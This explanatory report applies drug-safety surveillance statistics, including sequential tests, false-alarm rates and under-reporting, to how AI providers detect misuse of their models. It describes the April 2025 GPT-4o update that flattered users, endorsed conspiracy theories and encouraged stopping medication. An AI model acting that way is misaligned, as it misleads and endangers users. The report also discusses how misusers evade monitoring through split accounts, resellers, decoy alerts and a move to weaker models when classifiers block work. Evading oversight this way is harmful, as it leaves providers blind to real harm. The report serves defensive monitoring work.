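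Heart attacks are also common, so no single doctor would notice a modest rise. Suppose 1 in 100 older patients has a heart attack each year and a drug raises the risk by half. Detecting that rise takes an average of 28.5 expected cases, or 2,850 patient-years.

A large database can supply that many patients quickly, but the expected count must then be accurate. If patients who take the drug are frailer than the comparison group and would have had 20% more heart attacks anyway, even a harmless drug will eventually trigger an alarm. The same error would hardly matter for a drug that caused a tenfold rise in a disease that one person in a million develops each year. Yet the drug that raises heart attack risk, whose harm is harder to detect, causes five extra cases per 1,000 patient-years, more than 500 times the roughly 0.009 extra cases of the rare disease.

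Providers face the same problem with phishing emails. If a new model made phishing 20% more common, no single account would look unusual, and a small error in the baseline could hide the rise or create a false one.

### When the expected count is wrong

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured how many false alarms a bad baseline causes. They tested the 2009 swine flu vaccine against 93 conditions that it almost certainly doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm would be false. Every month for nine months, they compared each condition's rate in the 28 days after vaccination with its rate after ordinary doctor's visits the year before.

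| Correction | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Correction for bias only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

The intended rate was 5%. To correct for bias, Schuemie and colleagues measured how far the results for the harmless conditions differed from "no effect" and treated the spread as extra uncertainty in every test. This helped more than the correction for repeated looks. However, their simulations suggest that where bias exists, correcting for it also makes the test less likely to detect real harms.

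When they instead compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times, only 4.3% of the harmless conditions triggered an alarm, even without correction. A provider could similarly compare the same accounts before and after they switch to a new model. But many misusers open new accounts, which have no earlier record to compare.

AI providers can copy the harmless conditions more easily. A provider that releases a model with better coding skills could pick 50 patterns of misuse that those skills shouldn't affect, such as romance scams, and run the same test on each. If 15 trigger alarms, something is wrong with the baseline.

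Better detection is one likely cause of a rising count. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink's developers tested their methods on an old whooping cough vaccine that was known to cause more seizures than its replacement. The old vaccine looked safer. Recorded seizure rates had risen over the years, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. Similarly, if a provider improves its classifier in the same month that it launches a model, the model will appear to have caused a rise in misuse.

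### A baseline for a model with no history

A new model has no earlier rate of its own, and the old model's rate may be out of date. A staged release can provide a better comparison. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and gives the new model to 100,000 of them, chosen at random. Among the accounts still using the old model, reviewers confirm fraud in 5 per 100,000 each week, so the provider expects five cases a week among those with the new one. After two weeks, with ten cases expected, the MaxSPRT would need at least 20 to raise an alarm, using a critical value of 3.64 for a minimum of four cases and surveillance up to 100 expected cases. Because both groups use the service in the same weeks, a news event or a new classifier should affect them about equally, as long as the classifier works equally well on both models.

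The random choice matters because if the provider offers the model first to paying customers, or to whoever asks, the two groups will differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. For example, misusers may be among the people most eager to try it.

A staged release also provides little information about rare misuse. If 5 accounts in 10 million attempt a particular misuse each week, the provider should expect one case among the 100,000 accounts every 20 weeks. Even a fourfold rise would take about 30 weeks to detect. When the comparison data are limited, the expected count is also uncertain, but the ordinary MaxSPRT treats it as exact. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gives critical values for a version that allows for this uncertainty.

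A provider can try to forecast the baseline for rare behaviour before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt in a test set would produce a harmful answer. A prompt that produces one in a million attempts will almost certainly produce none in testing, but its probability is still informative. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of prompts rise predictably as the set grows, and used this trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This is more informative than the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit.

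The forecast predicts how the model responds, so to get an expected number of cases the provider must also estimate how many people will try to misuse the model. The old model's logs are a reasonable starting point for that estimate. A harder problem, which the rule of three shares, is that misusers' prompts may not resemble the test prompts. It is probably best to treat the forecast as a baseline for known methods of misuse. If the count rises well above that baseline, someone may have found a new method.

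### Testing reports as they arrive

When users complain about a system, nobody knows how many others had the same experience and said nothing. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test that needs only the reports and knowledge of who uses the system. It checks whether any group makes up a much larger share of the reports than of the users.

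One version of the test works like the gambler's fair game. Suppose one country has 5% of a provider's users, and the provider wants to know whether that country produces more than 10% of the reports, twice its share of users. The tester starts with a stake of 1. At the largest bet the method allows, each report from that country multiplies the stake by 1.9, and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the country produces exactly 10% of the reports, the stake stays the same on average (0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1). If it produces 30%, the stake grows by about 13% per report.

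To test 29 groups with a 10% overall chance of a false alarm, the tester waits for a stake to reach 29/0.1, or 290. At 13% growth that takes about 48 reports. Testing ten times as many groups would require only about 19 more, because the stake grows exponentially. (The real method starts with no bet and adjusts the size after every report, so it would be somewhat slower.)

Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Their tests identified men aged 18 to 29 as over-represented after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and on how large an excess it required. Reports reached those counts between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The results suggest that the tests might have found the pattern with fewer reports than researchers used at the time. But Dai and colleagues already knew to watch for myocarditis, because doctors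 had learned this from individual cases.

The test can establish that a group is over-represented in the reports, but this may be because its members are more likely to report harm, not because they suffer more of it. If a group has at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports and is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, its true risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

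Dai and colleagues used real US loan data to simulate complaints about refused mortgages and see what happens when reporting is less helpful. They were looking for harm to applicants who were refused even though their debts were low relative to their income. When applicants with high debts complained most, the tests raised alarms sooner but tended to flag groups that had suffered less. In one set of runs, the true risk for the first group flagged averaged only 1.05 times the overall rate.

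An AI provider could use the same test with countries, products or customer types as the groups. The test would depend on honest reports, and anyone who wanted to discredit a product could file a hundred false ones. It also works better for faults than for misuse, because victims of misuse often can't trace it to a model.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that users did notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had become so flattering that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Almost everyone could see this fault, and it made for entertaining posts. A duller problem that affected only a few people might never have attracted enough attention to be fixed.

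### Autonomous vehicles and late reports

Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on the news, which adds a delay. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 in the AI Incident Database and found that an average of 170 days passed before an incident was reported. The most recent months in such a database therefore look safer than they were.

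Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays with nowcasting, which estimates how many recent cases have not yet been reported. If a quarter of a month's incidents are usually reported by the end of that month, three reported incidents suggest a total of about 12. One more would raise the estimate to 16, so the correction is unreliable when counts are small, as they are for any emerging harm.

Providers have a milder version of the problem, because logs are available immediately but reviews take time. If reviewers have finished 60% of last week's flags, the provider should compare the confirmed cases with 60% of the expected number. Reviewers may also reverse earlier decisions. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, analysts can add cases discovered late to the current test without creating extra false alarms, but they need to adjust the threshold when earlier cases turn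 out not to be real.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether statistics could sort a type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Autonomous vehicles were a good test case because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles their vehicles drive. The researchers corrected the counts for reporting delays and, where they had the data, for the amount of use. They also considered media attention but judged that it didn't systematically distort the vehicle reports.

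The two sources hardly agreed. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting one series by a few months to allow for late reporting didn't improve the agreement much. When Abraham and colleagues used each source separately to assign a phase to each month, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

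They concluded that models need experts to interpret them, and demonstrated this by reading the incident reports for context that no formula could have drawn from monthly counts. They excluded Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and reasoned that the risk in California depended mainly on how many miles the vehicles drove. They then identified three turning points from the reports: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023.

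The evidence that the statistics failed is stronger than the evidence that experts succeed. Almost any method would have done poorly with no incidents in 57% of months. The people who did the expert reading already had the official figures, although they deliberately avoided using company safety reports. They also acknowledge that their reading identified changes in how many vehicles were on the road, not in how dangerous each one was. A fairer test would give the incident reports to several experts who hadn't seen the official data, ask each to assign the phases independently, and compare their answers with the collision record.

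## False alarms

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to misusers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of innocent accounts. The detector finds 90 misusers and flags about 10,000 innocent accounts. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, is 90/10,090, or about 0.9%.

This detector works fairly well, since a misuser is 900 times as likely as an innocent user to set it off. But innocent users outnumber misusers by 100,000 to 1, so a flagged account is still about 111 times as likely to be innocent as guilty. The odds are worse for emerging misuse. If only six people have discovered a new way to use the model for blackmail, the same detector flags about five of them along with 10,000 innocent accounts. The positive predictive value is therefore lowest while a kind of misuse is still new, when a warning would be most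 useful.

The usual remedy is a second check on every flagged account. Suppose this check confirms 95% of misusers and wrongly confirms 1% of innocent accounts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, about 86 misusers and 100 innocent accounts remain, so 46% of the remaining alerts are real.

The mistakes are probably related, though. The 10,000 innocent accounts are the ones that looked most like misusers, not a random selection. One might belong to a consultant who writes fake phishing emails for staff training, and the second check may well flag those emails for the same reason the detector did. If it wrongly confirms 20% of the innocent accounts instead of 1%, 2,000 of them remain and the positive predictive value is only 4%. The overlap is likely to be large when both checks are language models reading the same conversation. The mistakes should be more independent if the second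 check uses different information, such as payment records or a call to the customer's employer. A provider can find out how much the mistakes overlap by having people thoroughly investigate a few hundred randomly chosen accounts that failed both checks.

### Ten thousand comparisons

Statistical signals have a similar problem, with comparisons in place of accounts. If a provider tests all 10,000 combinations of 50 features and 200 patterns of misuse, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look significant even if nothing is wrong. (Repeating one comparison every month is a separate problem, which sequential tests solve.)

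The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result counts as a signal only if chance would produce it less than once in 200,000 tries. This keeps the chance of even one false signal below 5%, but it is very strict. The eight job-fraud accounts that used the form-filling feature would not count as a signal, because chance would produce that many about once in 130,000 tries.

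The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false signals but limits their expected share. The analyst ranks the results by how likely chance is to produce them, lowest first, and compares the kth probability with a limit of k × 5%/10,000. Every result down to the last one that meets its limit counts as a signal. If job fraud ranks second, its limit is 1 in 100,000 and it passes. On average, at most about one signal in 20 will be false. That seems better for early warning, because reading a false signal does little harm compared with missing a real one.

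Neither correction helps if researchers report only the comparisons that produced a signal. Anyone can download the FDA's adverse event reports, and online calculators produce a result within seconds. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) followed up 56 suspected new reactions, to 24 drugs, that other researchers had published on the basis of disproportionality. It found no later study that confirmed any of them. One later study of antiviral drugs found no link with adverse birth outcomes, which counts against a suspected link with miscarriage. Almost nobody had checked the others, so they may not have been false alarms.

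Other reviews found that more than 75% of published disproportionality studies left out information that readers need to understand or repeat them, and that more than two thirds misinterpreted or overstated their results. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presents a guideline for addressing these problems, called READUS-PV. A panel of 34 experts agreed on 32 recommendations for what a published study should contain. For example, it should give the threshold for a signal, all results with confidence intervals, an explanation of how the data were handled, and a statement that disproportionality alone can't prove cause.

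*The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) says the panel also agreed that a disproportionality result has little value unless someone reads the individual cases. It gives pancreatitis with GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, as an example of an unjustified alarm. But the guideline is a checklist for writing up a study, and following it doesn't make the study sound. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives speculative.

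The most useful recommendation for a provider is probably to present all results. An investigator who hears that invoice fraud is five times as common with the new model needs to know whether analysts tested only invoice fraud or picked the most extreme of 10,000 results.

### When a warning produces more reports

Before French doctors received a safety alert about pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, the national database contained no reports of heart valve disease in patients taking it. Afterwards it received 63, including five about cases from before the alert. Researchers call this kind of rise in reports after publicity stimulated reporting. Pergolide can damage heart valves, so here the publicity helped uncover a real harm.

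Publicity can also make a drug look more dangerous when the drug hasn't changed. After the manufacturer of cerivastatin, a statin used to lower cholesterol, withdrew it over a severe form of muscle breakdown, French reports of the same condition with other statins rose from 25 to 63, and their reporting odds ratio rose from 5.8 to 9.4. An analyst who hadn't followed the news might have concluded that the other statins had become more dangerous.

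It is unclear how often safety alerts increase reporting. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared reports before and after FDA alerts. For 43 drugs, it also made the comparison around a sham alert, an arbitrary date 15 months before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% over the next six months for 7 of these drugs after the real alert and for 7 after the sham one. Over a full year, reports of the specific reactions named in the alerts rose by at least 50% for 17 of 61 drug-reaction pairs after the real alert and for 33 after the sham one. The paper concluded that alerts have no significant effect on most reporting.

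The sham dates are a questionable control, though. The FDA often issues an alert because reports of a reaction have been climbing, and much of that climb would fall in the year after the sham date. The sham alert would appear to stimulate reporting, while the real one, which starts from a higher level, would appear to have no effect. Four of the five researchers also worked for a company that analyses the FDA's data, so they had a commercial interest in the data being reliable. Four of 16 other FDA warnings from 2010 to 2015 preceded a clear rise in reports of the reaction, and some of the largest rises also involved many legal claims. Publicity probably has little effect on reporting for most drugs and a very large effect for a few.

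With AI, publicity can change what people do as well as what they report. If a newspaper describes a new jailbreak, thousands of curious readers may paste it into a chatbot to see whether it works. The classifier will correctly flag these attempts, but most of the readers will try it once and lose interest. The provider should look for the few who adapt the published wording and keep going.

Publicity also makes the provider's own staff search harder for misuse. Unlike drug regulators, a provider can run its newest classifier on stored conversations from before the news story, so that the counts from before and after the story come from the same detector. This works only as far back as the provider keeps its logs, and not at all for customers with zero data retention.

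### The disputed Weber effect

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how British reports of reactions to a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers rose until about the end of each drug's second year on the market and then fell. He attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild reactions, and noted that reports of serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, stayed fairly constant. British guidelines at the time also told doctors to pay special attention to reactions in a drug's first two years. Later writers often extended the rise and fall, known as the "Weber effect", to all drugs. If they were right, a new drug would attract a burst of reports however safe it was, and would look worse than an older competitor.

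*The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) looked for the pattern in 334,984 FDA reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Average report counts rose for roughly the first three quarters after approval and then stayed about level. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year showed a significant one. *Diverging Safety Signals* still found the effect in European reports for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

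Hoffman's group, which was from the same company as the study of FDA alerts, didn't know how many patients took each drug. If sales doubled while reports stayed level, reports per patient halved, and their method can't detect that decline. They cite another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect. They also included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, which may have excluded some whose reports soon dwindled.

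An AI provider can avoid most of this argument by dividing the number of flags by the number of conversations. It should still expect a burst of flags after a launch, because journalists, researchers and hobbyists try to break a new model in its first days. The fairest comparison is with earlier models at the same age. If each of the last four models drew three times as many flags per million conversations in its first week as it did later, another tripling at the next launch is not a signal.

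### How many signals lead to action

The share of signals that prove real depends heavily on where the counting starts. Two thirds of the confirmed signals that the EU's safety committee finished assessing in 2025 led to changes in the product information. But the committee received only 33 signals from the European Medicines Agency, whose staff had examined 1,201 potential ones, or about one in 36. (This is approximate, because some signals carry over from one year to the next.)

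Drug companies did worse. In a pilot that ran from February 2018 to the end of 2025, they searched EudraVigilance themselves and sent regulators 61 separate signals. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one.

Signals that the FDA publishes have a much better record, but FDA staff choose which ones to publish, so that record is a poor guide to how often a raw statistical alert is right. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) examined 603 potential signals that the agency published between 2008 and 2019. Of the 413 that the agency had resolved by December 2021, 78% led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the label.

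Regulatory action doesn't prove that a drug caused the harm either. Among 57 resolved signals with relevant published research, the research supported the FDA's action for only 17. The agency may have had evidence that it didn't publish, or it may have acted on weak evidence because adding a line to a label takes little effort.

A provider that reports its accuracy should give the number of flags, reviews and bans. The share of reviewed accounts that it bans is a poor measure on its own, because a reviewer who simply trusts the classifier will ban accounts that it flagged by mistake, which makes the classifier look nearly perfect.

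### Using harmless cases to measure the error

A more direct way to measure false alarms is to run the detector on cases where there is nothing to find, which epidemiologists call negative controls. The 93 conditions that the swine flu vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause are an example, and a sham alert is meant to be one too.

In 2014 Schuemie and colleagues proposed empirical calibration, which uses negative controls to correct the significance of other results. They later used it to correct for bias in the swine flu study. The method subtracts the controls' average error from each result and adds the spread of those errors to the result's uncertainty.

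Suppose a provider launches a new model and compares its flag rate with the old model's in 50 kinds of use known to be harmless. The ratios should all be close to 1. Instead, after allowing for random noise, their logarithms average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers, which give the classifier more text to misclassify. Meanwhile, flags for malware have risen by 50%, which is a log ratio of 0.405, with a standard error of 0.15.

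Without calibration, z = 0.405/0.15 = 2.7

With calibration, z = (0.405 − 0.10)/√(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.305/0.25 = 1.2

Chance alone would produce a z of 2.7 or more, in either direction, about once in 140 tries, and a z of 1.2 or more in over a fifth of tries. The rise in malware flags may still be real, but the data no longer provide much evidence for it.

Providers can also measure a classifier's false positive rate on types of conversation known to be harmless. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find harmless conversations that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged. These included requests for help with CVs, programming questions about security or networks, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The CVs may have triggered a rule against tracking people because they contain so much personal information. A provider can test every new version of a classifier on such conversations,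 but it needs a large sample. By the rule of three, a classifier that flags none of 3,000 harmless conversations could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.1%, the rate that produced 10,000 false alarms in the opening example.

Suitable controls are hard to choose. Cake recipes are harmless, but they will never confuse a malware classifier, so they can't be used to study its mistakes. Computer security coursework would be much more informative, but attackers can pretend to be students. If 2% of the "harmless" coursework comes from attackers, the provider will count some of the classifier's correct flags as errors and may loosen a classifier that was working well. Vaccine researchers don't have this problem because nobody disguises vaccine injuries as unrelated ones. A provider could reduce the risk by drawing its controls from customers whose identity and work it has verified, such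 as a bank's security team, though their work may not resemble a student's.

### What false alarms cost

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each of the 10,090 flagged accounts, finding the 90 misusers among them takes about 1,680 hours, or a week of work for 42 people. Sidhu and colleagues warn that balancing sensitivity against this burden may get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow. Reviewers who see more than 100 false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss them all. Misusers could exploit this by setting off thousands of alerts from throwaway accounts while the real misuse continues elsewhere. Another AI model can do the first round of review cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

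False alarms also harm innocent users. A wrongful ban can cut someone off from their work and past conversations, and when a business is wrongly banned, all its customers may lose a product. If 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes, 114,000 accounts were wrongly banned, though the true share could be far lower.

Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans are wrong. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 4,000 owners appeal and 200 of them win. The successful appeals are 5% of appeals and 0.2% of bans. The 5% probably overestimates the rate of wrongful bans, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, while the 0.2% is probably too low, because many innocent people open an account with a competitor instead. It would be better to have new reviewers judge a random sample of bans without knowing the original decision.

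Not banning an account after a single violation also helps limit the harm from false alarms. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic generally didn't remove accounts for a single violation in 2024, although it did remove coordinated networks of accounts.

False alarms also fall unevenly across users. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to people who work in computer security, and these accounts receive 9,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. Their false positive rate is 9%, compared with about 0.01% for everyone else. If each month's 9% were chosen at random, 68% of the group would be flagged at least once a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, because their work doesn't change.

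False alarms that drive away security researchers could leave everyone less secure, because these researchers find and repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit. False alarms are also a problem in biology, where a researcher developing a vaccine may ask much the same questions about a virus as someone who wants to spread it. A provider can offer verified researchers a more permissive classifier, which should remove many of the false alarms but would also make their accounts much more valuable to steal.

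### Setting thresholds by severity

When a provider sets a detector's threshold, it decides how many innocent accounts it is willing to flag to catch one more misuser. Suppose a provider has 10 million innocent accounts and 100 misusers. It makes its detector more sensitive, so that it finds 99 of the misusers instead of 90 but wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts instead of 0.1%. That adds 90,000 false alarms, or 10,000 for each extra misuser caught. Hardly anyone would accept that many to catch a spammer, but it might be worthwhile to catch someone building a biological weapon.

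Let p be the probability that a flagged account is misusing the model, H the harm from failing to act on a real case, and C the harm from acting against an innocent user. Acting is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(C + H). The table gives this threshold for some invented values of H and C, measured in units of one unnecessary review.

| Action | Spam (H = 10) | Biological weapon (H = 100,000) |
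|---|---|---|
| Review the account (C = 1) | 9% | 0.001% |
| Ban the account (C = 100) | 91% | 0.1% |

Only 0.9% of the original detector's alerts were real. At that rate, a provider following this rule should review every alert about biological weapons, but ignore alerts about spam or wait for stronger evidence.

The rule also appears to recommend banning every account flagged for biological weapons, including about 111 innocent users for each guilty one, because it compares a ban only with doing nothing. It would be better for the provider to block the answer, review the account within the hour and then decide whether to ban it. A severe harm should therefore greatly lower the threshold for a review or a temporary block, which impose little burden and can be reversed, but it should lower the threshold for a permanent ban much less. Similarly, one report of a designated medical event can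 be enough for European drug regulators to start a review, but it is rarely enough for them to take a medicine off the market.

Even with thresholds, reviewers may get more alerts than they have time to check. The provider can then rank alerts by p × H and start at the top. A 1% chance of a harm rated at 100,000 ranks well above a 90% chance of one rated at 10. The ranking depends on harm ratings that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and each team has a reason to exaggerate the kind of harm it works on. It therefore makes sense for one group to set all the ratings before any alerts arrive.

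Emerging misuse has no rating because nobody has named it yet. A provider could give each unfamiliar pattern a provisional rating based on the worst plausible outcome, then revise it once someone has read the first few cases.

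## Cases that never reach the record

A provider can measure its false alarms by investigating the accounts it flagged, but it has no list of the misusers it missed. Drug regulators have the same problem. Researchers measure under-reporting, the share of real cases that never reach the surveillance system, by looking for the missing cases in other sources, such as hospital records.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

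Suppose researchers read every patient's record in a hospital and find 100 drug reactions, but the regulator's database contains only six of them. The under-reporting rate is then 94%. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir, covers 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries and reports the same figure as the median. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. To estimate real cases, a regulator would have to multiply reports by about 5.6 at the lower figure and by 50 at the higher one, so the median isn't much use as a correction factor.

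Doctors leave most drug reactions unreported, even serious ones. In general practice, five studies put median under-reporting at 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median remained at 95% for serious reactions. Another 19 studies each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, and their median was 85%.

Reporting rates vary even more between individual examples. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and the national programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

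These percentages are rough, because the two sources in each comparison may not count the same thing. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compares British reports of 20 types of reaction with hospital admissions for the same conditions. The ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0% to 130%. A ratio above 100% can't be a true reporting rate, so doctors and hospital coders must have classified patients differently for some conditions. Some countries have no recent figures. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that current estimates of under-reporting by German health professionals and consumers aren't available.

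### Why doctors don't report

In 1976 the researcher Inman proposed a list of reasons for not reporting, known as the "seven deadly sins", which others have since extended. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, looked for these reasons in 65 studies, most of them surveys. The table shows how many studies mentioned each reason and the average share of respondents in those studies who gave it.

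| Reason | What it means | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what or how to report | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that medicines on sale are already known to be safe | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
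| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| Indifference | Believing that one report makes no difference | 28% | 24% |

Under-reporting also affects the surveys themselves. Response rates ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the 65 studies described the non-respondents. Someone too busy to report a drug reaction is probably also too busy to fill in a questionnaire about it, so lethargy may be more common than the table shows.

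Most of these reasons look fixable, but García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their previous review in 2009. Training raises reporting, but the effect fades, so the training has to be repeated. An AI provider that relies on tips from business customers should expect their staff to have the same reasons for not reporting, plus a commercial one: a firm may not want to tell its supplier that the firm's own product is helping fraudsters. Gailmard and colleagues warn that even under a legal mandate, compliance will be limited or superficial unless reporting is in the reporters' own interest.

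### When missing reports delay a signal and when they distort it

Suppose a drug causes two cases of liver failure a month, and a regulator needs three reports before it will investigate. If doctors report every case, the regulator will have three reports in about six weeks. If they report 6% of cases, it will take an average of 50 cases, or 25 months.

If doctors report 6% of cases for every drug and every reaction, underreporting only delays detection, because the reporting odds ratio stays the same. The ratio can also stay the same when reporting rates differ. Suppose doctors report reactions to new drugs twice as often as reactions to old ones, and report liver failure five times as often as headaches whichever drug is involved. Both factors appear in the top and bottom of the ratio and cancel out.

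The factors don't cancel if doctors are especially likely to report one reaction to one product, which does happen. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) estimated what share of cases reached the US system for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

| Vaccine | Anaphylaxis cases reported | Guillain-Barré cases reported |
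|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 13% | 12% |
| HPV (four-strain) | 24% | 64% |
| 2009 swine flu | 76% | 15–55% |

If seasonal flu vaccine and swine flu vaccine caused anaphylaxis equally often, a simple count of reports per dose would still make the swine flu vaccine appear to cause it almost six times as often. The odds ratio doesn't solve the problem either, because if the true rates of anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome were the same after HPV vaccine as after seasonal flu vaccine, Guillain-Barré syndrome would still look (64/24)/(12/13), or 2.9, times as prominent in the reports for the HPV vaccine.

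The same unevenness appears in reports to the FDA about ordinary medicines. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared the number of reported reactions with the number expected from drug labels and published research. For statins, reports ranged from about 0.01% to 44% of the expected number, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs, they exceeded 100%, which again shows that the expected numbers are rough estimates.

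Suppose a provider's classifiers catch half of malware requests in both the chat product and the coding agent, but catch half of phishing requests in the chat product and only a tenth in the coding agent. Even if misusers requested malware and phishing in the same proportions in both products, the ratio of detected malware to detected phishing would be five times as high in the coding agent. Investigators might then spend months on malware there and miss the phishing. As with RotaShield, a count may look reassuringly low only because the system misses cases.

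### What an AI provider can't see

Doctors who don't report a drug reaction are mostly busy or unsure. Some gaps in an AI provider's records are equally innocent, as when a contract promises a hospital that its prompts won't be stored. Other gaps are created by people who don't want a record to exist. The main kinds of gap differ in what remains visible.

| Gap | What the provider misses | What may still be visible |
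|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | What users and the model wrote | Account details, volume of use, results of live checks |
| Resold access | Who the real user is | The text, under the reseller's name |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | All use on other people's computers | Harm that victims or police report |
| Work spread over several accounts or providers | The project as a whole | Fragments that may look harmless |
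| Victims who don't know AI was involved | The harm | The conversations that led to it |

Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse includes examples of most of these cases. One actor in China built targeting software for electronic warfare with Claude while running a separate model on an internal network, where no provider could monitor its use. The studio behind the fake dating apps used one company's model to suggest replies for its paid workers and another model to make profile pictures, so no single provider saw the whole operation. The apps' users had no reason to complain to Anthropic because they thought they were talking to humans.

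Sometimes the user doesn't know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anyone harmed by an answer would have complained to Moonshot instead of Anthropic. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the record of their activity began under an innocent customer's name.

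Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm from AI, and that some incidents, especially those whose effects are thinly spread, will become known only if the people affected report them.

These gaps are more likely to hide careful misusers, so they leave the record biased as well as incomplete. Anthropic remarks that open malicious intent is often a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. A profile of misusers based on banned accounts therefore mostly describes the careless ones. If a provider trains its next classifier on those accounts, it will mainly improve at detecting the kind of misuser it already catches.

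### Five biology cases and a 30-day search

Biology cases can have several of these gaps at once. Anthropic published five cases, four of them dated to May 2026, in which researchers used Claude for work that could lead to either medicines or weapons. It says it is not asserting that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

The covert platform that Anthropic found by following up the blocked chikungunya application was hard to shut down. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, helped to take down the network behind them and warned other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform again under new identities. Its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The virus research had also continued, and Claude was helping to edit the results.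 The number of accounts closed would therefore have overstated the ban's success.

In the second case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so all of it took place on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The classifiers seem to have limited how much the researcher benefited, but an analyst who checked only the strongest models might have concluded that nobody was attempting this research.

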